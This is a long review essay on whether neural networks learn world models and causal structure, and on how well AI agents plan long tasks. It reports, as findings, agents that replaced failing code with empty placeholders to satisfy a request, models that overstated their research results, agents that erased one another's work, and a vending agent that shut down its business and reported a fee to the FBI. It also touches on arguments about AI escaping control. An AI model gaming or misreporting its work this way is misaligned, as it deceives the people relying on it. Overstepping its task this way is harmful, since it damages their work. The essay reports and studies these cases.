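The best-known early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and every move must trap at least one enemy disc, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. It received no rules and no picture of the board, and the names of the squares were 60 unrelated words. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a version trained without any games that began with one of them had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

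Linear probes misread at least a fifth of the squares. Probes with two layers misread only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with more than 25% in an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe would read a slightly different board, with one disc changed from white to black, for example. They did this by gradient descent:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x stands for the activations, α for the step size, and L for the probe's loss with the altered board as the correct answer. The weights stay fixed. The researchers had to repeat the edit in later layers, because those layers partly restored the original board from information that the first edit had not changed. After these edits, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board, so the network's internal representation of the board helped determine its predictions.

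The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network instead records each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and that linear probes can recover the board in that form. A failed probe is therefore also weak evidence that information is absent, since the network may store it in another form.

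Othello-GPT's record of the board is more than a list of which moves tend to follow which, but Richens and colleagues don't count a record of the state alone as a world model.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that had learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone, with no built-in component for predicting the environment. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

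The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Linear probes that used only the 32 activations for a square predicted both facts much better than probes that used the picture of the board. The plans the probes read out grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

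Bush and colleagues made the edits in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random patterns of similar size. The table shows the percentage of edits to each layer that succeeded.

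| Layer | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, which shows why the comparison is necessary, but the probe's patterns did much better in every case.

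In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights of a network of the same design build its plan. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation for every square. They found that 59 of these channels store planned paths. A channel for "right", for instance, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

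The weights between the path channels pass activity to the next square in the channel's direction, just as a push moves a box. They therefore contain part of a model of what the player's actions do. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it so that another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

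They also found that the earlier probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan, like v in the invented example. Edits based on a probe for the player's movements changed the next action as intended in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the path channels.

This is strong evidence that training for reward can produce a planner, at least in this game. The network applies the same computation at every square, which helped because pushes work the same way everywhere in the game. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

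### Rhymes chosen in advance

Anthropic's researchers found a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model. They traced its computation with a second network, trained to imitate the model's internal steps using features that people can interpret more easily. The Decoder reports that when Claude writes verse, it first picks suitable rhyming words and then builds each line to lead up to one of them. When the researchers changed the target word, the model wrote a different poem, so the choice of rhyme affected the words before it.

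Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompts examined, whereas an analysis of the weights covers every input. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls the Claude study qualitative and proposes much simpler measures of implicit planning that researchers can apply to rhymes and question answering. A line of verse is also easy to plan, because the model writes every word and nothing outside the text can interfere. Still, the Claude study contradicts the idea that a system that produces one word at a time can't prepare for a later one.

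### Good directions from an impossible map

The evidence against world models comes mostly from networks that predict well but fail when the task changes slightly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" or "north". A network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route for 99% of new pairs of places, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could read the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

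Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network treated a place the same way however a driver had reached it. Two drivers who reach a corner by different streets and are going to the same destination have the same legal ways to continue, but the network allowed the same continuations in only about 10% of such cases. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted each network's routes. These maps had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

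In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid for different chances of a detour at each turn.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

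The routes in the first training set averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of 38-turn routes (0.99³⁸) would have no detour, which is close to the 69% that were valid. So the network seems to have failed almost every time it had to leave its route.

The network trained on random walks hardly ever failed, because its training data included examples of what can follow a pointless turn. It was also trained on about thirty times as many routes, but quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. A third network, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, had about ten times as many as the first and handled detours no better. The random-walk network's map was still impossible, and the network allowed the same continuations in only half of the cases where it should have, so an incoherent map doesn't always mean fragile behaviour.

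Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. When unexpected moves were forced on them, the model trained on random games still played almost perfectly legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games are a narrow sample of legal games, much as shortest routes are a narrow sample of possible routes. But there were also far fewer championship games (about 140,000 before the researchers set some aside for testing), so we can't tell from this comparison whether the variety or the amount of training data made the difference.

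### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits would learn the law behind them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

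By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to output this force, giving it the true values for a small sample. If it had been using Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples. Its forces were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's output for five samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, three of which left out the distance altogether. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions. The five formulas may not be laws that the network follows, since the program returns its best fit even when the numbers have no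 clear pattern. But they do show that the network had no consistent force law to draw on.

One objection is that the task never required the law. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so there was little need to represent that mass to predict the training data. The researchers partly allowed for this by providing two true force values for each test system. Only the distance changes within a system, but the network still failed. It also failed after training on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

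A second objection applies to their Othello results. They found that their networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, and those moves are all a network needs to know for move prediction. But by their own figures, a network of the Othello-GPT type that had first been trained on moves scored 95.6% at judging which colour had more discs on the board, compared with 75.4% for one that learned this task from scratch. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the network much more about the board than which moves it allowed, though not everything.

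### Training choices that lead to the true law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network failed and found three causes. The first was the format of the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring intervals are close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of position from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, too imprecise for calculating a force that depends on distance. In a simpler problem, the researchers found that the unexplained part followed

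1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the error by 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by 2.2, so finer intervals need more than proportionally more data.

Using plain numbers for the positions removes this problem, but small errors then build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs.

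The third cause was that the network could see too much of the past. Planets obey a rule that needs only the last two positions. If p(t) is the position at time t and Δ a short time step, then approximately

p(t + Δ) = 2p(t) − p(t − Δ) + a · Δ²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to work out a, which amounts to working out the force. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Probes found both solutions. With two positions, a linear probe read the force with an R² of 0.999, and the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a hundred positions, it read the ellipse with 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.

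The same type of network can therefore learn either description, depending on a single setting. But the evidence comes only from probes, as the researchers didn't edit the network's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit would change. They also gave every sun the same mass, whereas the earlier study varied it tenfold. The network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to infer an unknown mass. And people who already knew Newton's law chose the setting. The longer view gave more accurate predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept the network that fits ellipses.

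### Agents that succeed with a poor world model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three designs for agents with a built-in world model on simple control tasks. They gave each model a series of actions, had it predict its own internal state several steps ahead, and compared the prediction with the state it inferred after seeing what actually happened. A perfect model would score 100%.

An agent called TD-MPC2 could swing up the pole using camera images, although its score after ten steps was only 29.6%, compared with 97.4% when it received exact positions and velocities. To find out why it succeeded, researchers removed the parts that had learned which actions and situations bring reward, and planned with the world model alone. Performance from images then dropped sharply, because the agent had relied mostly on learned reactions.

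Good short-term prediction wasn't enough for the task either. LeWM, a design that learns its world model without reward, scored 96.7% when predicting ten steps ahead from images but still failed, because a full swing takes much longer than ten steps. Part of the difficulty was that a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Supplying the true velocities improved the predictions of two of the three designs, but didn't reliably improve their reward.

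Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all world models fail in this way. The theorems that show world models are necessary apply to agents that can pursue many long goals, while most of these agents learned a single task. Reactions that work for one task are easier to learn than a model that would also work for other tasks.

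### Local rules or a causal model

Training keeps whatever reduces the loss, so a collection of local rules can survive if the training data rarely include cases where the rules fail. Such cases are rare in shortest routes and championship games but common in random walks, random games and Sokoban levels. In Sokoban, a push that works in one layout of walls can make another layout unsolvable. The network's design also matters because it affects which solution is easiest to learn. Making a network larger doesn't substitute for suitable data or design. The taxi network that learned from varied shortest routes had 1.5 billion parameters, about seventeen times as many as the one that learned from plain shortest routes, and was no more coherent.

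Whether such a model is causal depends partly on what the data record. In Othello and on the street map, each recorded move is an action, and the current state and the move together determine the next state. No hidden cause can affect both the move and its result, so

P(next state | state, move) = P(next state | state, do(move))

A network that learns this relation from records has learned the effects of moves without making one. These conditions are the most favourable for passive learning, and records of medical treatment or human driving seldom meet them.

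The orbit data contain no actions. If a spacecraft pushed a planet into a new orbit, a network that fits an ellipse through the last hundred positions would mix points from before and after the push, and would predict wrongly until its input no longer included the old ones. A network that computes the force from the last two positions would be right again almost at once. Both predict well on undisturbed orbits, so the data give no reason to prefer the one that would recover quickly from a push. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that compute forces would perform better in conditions outside their training data.

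## Planning over long tasks in complex environments

A plan is a chain of predictions, each starting from the state that the previous one forecast. How hard planning is depends on the environment, and the critics' argument says only that the world is complex. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the planner's situation with a standard framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. At time t the environment e is in a state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ that may reveal only part of it. The agent then takes an action aₜ, which leads to a new state:

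oₜ ~ p( · | sₜ, e)

sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ, e)

where ~ means "is drawn from". The agent can't look up sₜ, so it has to choose its action from its goal and its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far.

A hypothetical shopkeeper who sells tinned soup shows why this can be difficult. She sees how many tins she sells but not how many her customers still have at home, so the same weekly sales may call for a large or a small order. The rules may also change. The framework keeps e fixed during a task, but in a real town a supplier can close or the government can tax salt, and what she learned earlier then misleads her.

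Other people respond to what she does. A price cut may bring in 20 extra customers a day until the shop across the road cuts its prices too, and then the gain shrinks to five. She could not predict this from records of earlier cuts that the rival ignored.

Effects may also be delayed. Suppose deliveries take five days and she orders 50 tins every evening while the shelf is empty. By the time the first 50 arrive, she has ordered 250. She correctly believed that ordering fills the shelf, and her only mistake was about how long it takes.

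Finally, the effect of two actions together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Opening the shop on Sundays and putting up posters about it might bring in 200 dollars a week, but neither would bring in anything alone, since customers need both to know about the Sunday opening and to find the shop open. If the owner tried one change at a time, she would see no gain from either and drop both.

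### Early planning tests

Language models did poorly on the best-known early tests of planning, even though those tests had none of these difficulties. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a puzzle called Blocksworld, in which the planner restacks blocks into a given order by moving one at a time. The question describes the whole state and all the rules, and every move takes effect immediately. GPT-4 solved about a third of these puzzles. When the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, it solved fewer than 5%, which suggests that it had relied on familiar wording.

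In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. It solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of a set that needed at least 20 moves. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a well-known planning program, on a harder collection of puzzles. Disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had for earlier models.

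So the claim that language models can't plan, common in 2023, is out of date for puzzles of this kind. But the text of these puzzles gives the model the causal rules it needs, while an agent in a shop or a laboratory has to work out many of them while it acts.

### How errors build up

Suppose that a plan has 100 steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the agent catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and the plan succeeds 90% of the time. With an error rate e, a share r of errors repaired and n steps,

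P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The table gives some values for an error rate of 1%.

| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Only the rate of unrepaired errors, e(1 − r), matters, so repairing nine in ten errors helps as much as making a tenth as many. This weakens the third step of the critics' argument. A planner needs a very accurate causal model if it must forecast all 100 steps in advance, but if it can check its progress, it needs only a model good enough for the next few steps and a way to detect errors.

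The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors caused by a wrong causal belief are not. The belief produces the same mistake whenever the agent relies on it, and it can also make the agent misread the result when it checks its work. If the shopkeeper wrongly believes that deliveries come overnight, she will take the empty shelf as a sign that the supplier has lost her order. Trying again fixes independent errors, but it corrects a wrong belief only if the agent can learn from the results what was wrong with it.

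An agent can repair more of its errors when it can easily test and undo its actions. A programmer can run a changed program in seconds and restore the old version with one command. An AI researcher can repeat an experiment, but the computing for a single project may cost thousands of dollars. A player can usually restart a level in an unfamiliar computer game. A shopkeeper who sets bad prices for a month can't recover the lost income or the customers those prices drove away.

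### How long a task agents can complete

The most widely used measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and consists mostly of software work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do most of the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts sets each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

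P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In early 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR published its latest measurements in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

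The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

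METR's data don't fit well with reading the horizon as the length of plan an agent can carry out before errors overwhelm it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only one task in 64 would have had six successes in a row, and another one in 64 would have had six failures. GPT-5 evidently lacked something that particular tasks required. It could have been a causal belief, a fact or a skill, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

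In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Difficulty rises steadily only outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

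### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. METR says they are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result. It compares the times humans took on its tasks to those of a new hire or freelancer, since an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

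Tests on real work give lower figures. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), figures that OpenAI published in November show that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Success varied greatly even within software, as agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

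Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. He compared agents' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, horizons based on METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the METR-based horizons are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. A high threshold such as 80% is also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as set. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

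The gap may be real, but it doesn't show that plans fail as they get longer. Naam put the METR-based horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure was about 12 minutes. If errors built up at a constant rate, an agent that completed 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete only 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%, of three-hour ones. OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours is 46%. The 12-minute and 46% figures may describe different months and mixtures of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many of the failures on short tasks probably had causes unrelated to length, such as missing background information.

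### Porting Bun to Rust

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the work took 11 days, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

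Sumner first talked with Claude for three hours, and Claude turned the results into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for bugs. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then applied the fixes. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once.

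The first complete translation did not run. At one stage the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through the list. They then turned to Bun's existing tests, which worked for both the old and new versions because they are written in a third language. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The final version passed every test, with more than a million checks on each of three operating systems, and nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

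In the formula's terms, the error rate was high, but the agents could repair almost everything because most errors had a known location and a quick test. The agents' foresight also mattered. In one case, a piece of code passed memory to a library that would use and release it a moment later, but the code released the memory itself as soon as it finished. The library would have used memory that had already been released, then released it again. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewing copy of Claude predicted the delayed failure by reading the code.

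About two minutes after the main translation began, several copies of Claude working in the same workspace disrupted one another by running commands that set aside or erased unsaved changes. Each command would have been reasonable for a programmer working alone. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This was more a way of meeting the request without achieving its purpose than a wrong belief about what the change would do. Sumner stopped both problems by changing the agents' instructions.

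The new version introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, Bun's `assert` checks a condition and always runs the code inside it. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks similar, but it runs only in the developers' debugging version, not in the version users receive. One such line added a file to the list used for live reloading, so reloading broke for some projects but still worked in the debugging version. The failure resembles reliance on a spurious feature, since similar-looking code usually does the same thing, and the exceptions showed up only under other conditions. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19.

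Willison (2026) independently confirmed that the new version is in use. He searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his computer and found the number of an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files.

The port is good evidence that agents can complete a very large project when they can check nearly every step, but weaker evidence that they can plan one. Sumner chose to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, designed the cycle of writing and review, and watched the output for most of the 11 days. The agents also had the old program as an exact specification of what the new one should do, which is rare in software and even less common in other kinds of work.

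### Planning research

Researchers have no finished version to copy, and a failed experiment often has several possible explanations. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

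Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar division in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results.

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, reports more favourable results. A model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. The study compared models with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as this expert baseline, and the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

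These results are compatible, partly because they come from different models and partly because they measure different skills. In TasteVal, each experiment helped to guide the next, and a model that uses results this well can't be restricted to passive correlations. Epoch AI's task also required an idea worth refining, and disappointing results don't show where to find a better one. The overstated write-ups point to another weakness, because an agent that mistakes a small gain for success has no reason to keep looking and so corrects fewer of its errors. None of this identifies a particular false causal belief as the source of the failures.

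METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did poorly there too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links this weakness to training. Reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The lack of quick feedback therefore hinders an agent both during training and while it carries out a plan.

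AI companies have so far divided the work accordingly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Even this arrangement may have large effects. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

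### Unfamiliar games

Games can isolate the problem of learning an environment's rules while acting in it. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels add new rules. People could solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

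The score depends partly on how few actions a system needs compared with people, so even a system that wins loses points if it is slow. A low score could therefore mean that the system had a wrong theory of the game, or that it took too long to find the correct one. The launch results also predate GPT-6 Astra and other models that are much better at experiments. Better software around the models brought agents about level with people in the DiG-bench games, so it may help here too.

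### Running a shop

Running a small business involves most of the difficulties in the soup example. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email, set its own prices and could keep notes. No single decision is hard, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens.

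Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its results varied widely, and its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, in which agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these breakdowns and the point at which a model's context filled up, so a simple shortage of memory doesn't explain them. Some began with a false belief about a delayed effect. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived on the expected day and tried to restock the machine before the goods were there. When this failed, it decided to close the business, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Waiting a day or checking the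 stock again would have corrected the original mistake, and most of the damage came from how the agent reacted to the failure.

Newer models did better on a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. Claude Opus 4.5 ended with about $5,000 on average in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so an agent could stay profitable for a year and still follow a plan far from the best one.

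Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts.

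Claude also failed to act on causal knowledge it had. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claude agreed that this was a problem and could explain how the discounts affected profits. It announced a plan to end them, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and that it needed better tools and instructions.

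A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. The shop largely stopped losing money, though staff could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer. Previously, it tended to promise a low price and fast delivery without checking either.

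## What causal limits imply about dangerous action

The critics conclude that systems that plan poorly pose limited danger. They argue that if a system can't foresee the results of its actions, its harmful projects will fail along with the rest. An agent that sells metal cubes for less than it paid for them, for example, doesn't look like a threat to a country. Several well-known writers reach a similar conclusion about danger, but they disagree about what limits it, and most of them don't attribute the limit to how neural networks learn causes.

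### Different grounds for reassurance

Landgrebe and Smith make the most sweeping case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They define it as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence, and argue that the only way to build it would be to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. That would take a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves, and they hold that nobody can ever build such a model of a complex system like the brain. They conclude that machines can't escape human control by designing ever more intelligent successors. At least in the early stages, a machine attempting this would have to persuade people to help it with a series of complicated goals, and they think only a general intelligence could succeed at that.

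The barrier Landgrebe and Smith describe is mathematical and applies to every kind of software. If they were right, a machine could not get past it by running experiments. Causation plays some part in their argument, since they write that predicting natural processes requires causal models in mathematical form, and they cite Pearl's complaint that learning machines can't answer causal questions.

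Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that it is practically impossible with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. They kept the same core argument in their second edition (2025). The weakest premise of that argument, when it is applied to danger, is that general intelligence requires emulating a brain. Nobody had to model a brain to produce systems that now choose AI experiments more efficiently than recruited experts. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow, but a machine could fall short of that and still do serious damage.

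LeCun's doubts are about how general intelligence will be built and how soon. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes a 2023 paper in which he and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". They recommended learning through direct interaction with the environment instead. In 2024 LeCun said that general intelligence would take years, maybe decades. None of this implies that a machine trained the way he recommends would be safe.

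The Brookings commentary comes closest to the critics' argument. It lists causal and counterfactual reasoning, long-term planning and memory among the weaknesses of current models, and infers that dangerous general intelligence is remote. It concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to work on alignment, which means making a system's goals match what its developers intend. As support, it said in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were carrying out well-defined research tasks, so that claim no longer supports the argument.

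The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* on institutions. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. Power depends on things like autonomy and access to resources, which people can withhold. They expect people to keep control through familiar engineering methods, such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety threshold. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

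Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that many practical tasks contain uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes an earlier version of this argument from Lawrence, who wrote in 2016 that uncertainty builds up as a forecaster looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) similarly argued that a self-improving machine might rewrite its own software, but its predictions would still depend on the quality of its data.

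This kind of limit comes from the world itself, so it applies to people too. If politics can't be predicted more than a few months ahead, neither an AI system nor those trying to stop it can see further. A system with no more foresight than a capable politician could still do as much harm as that politician.

### Pearl's doubts in 2023

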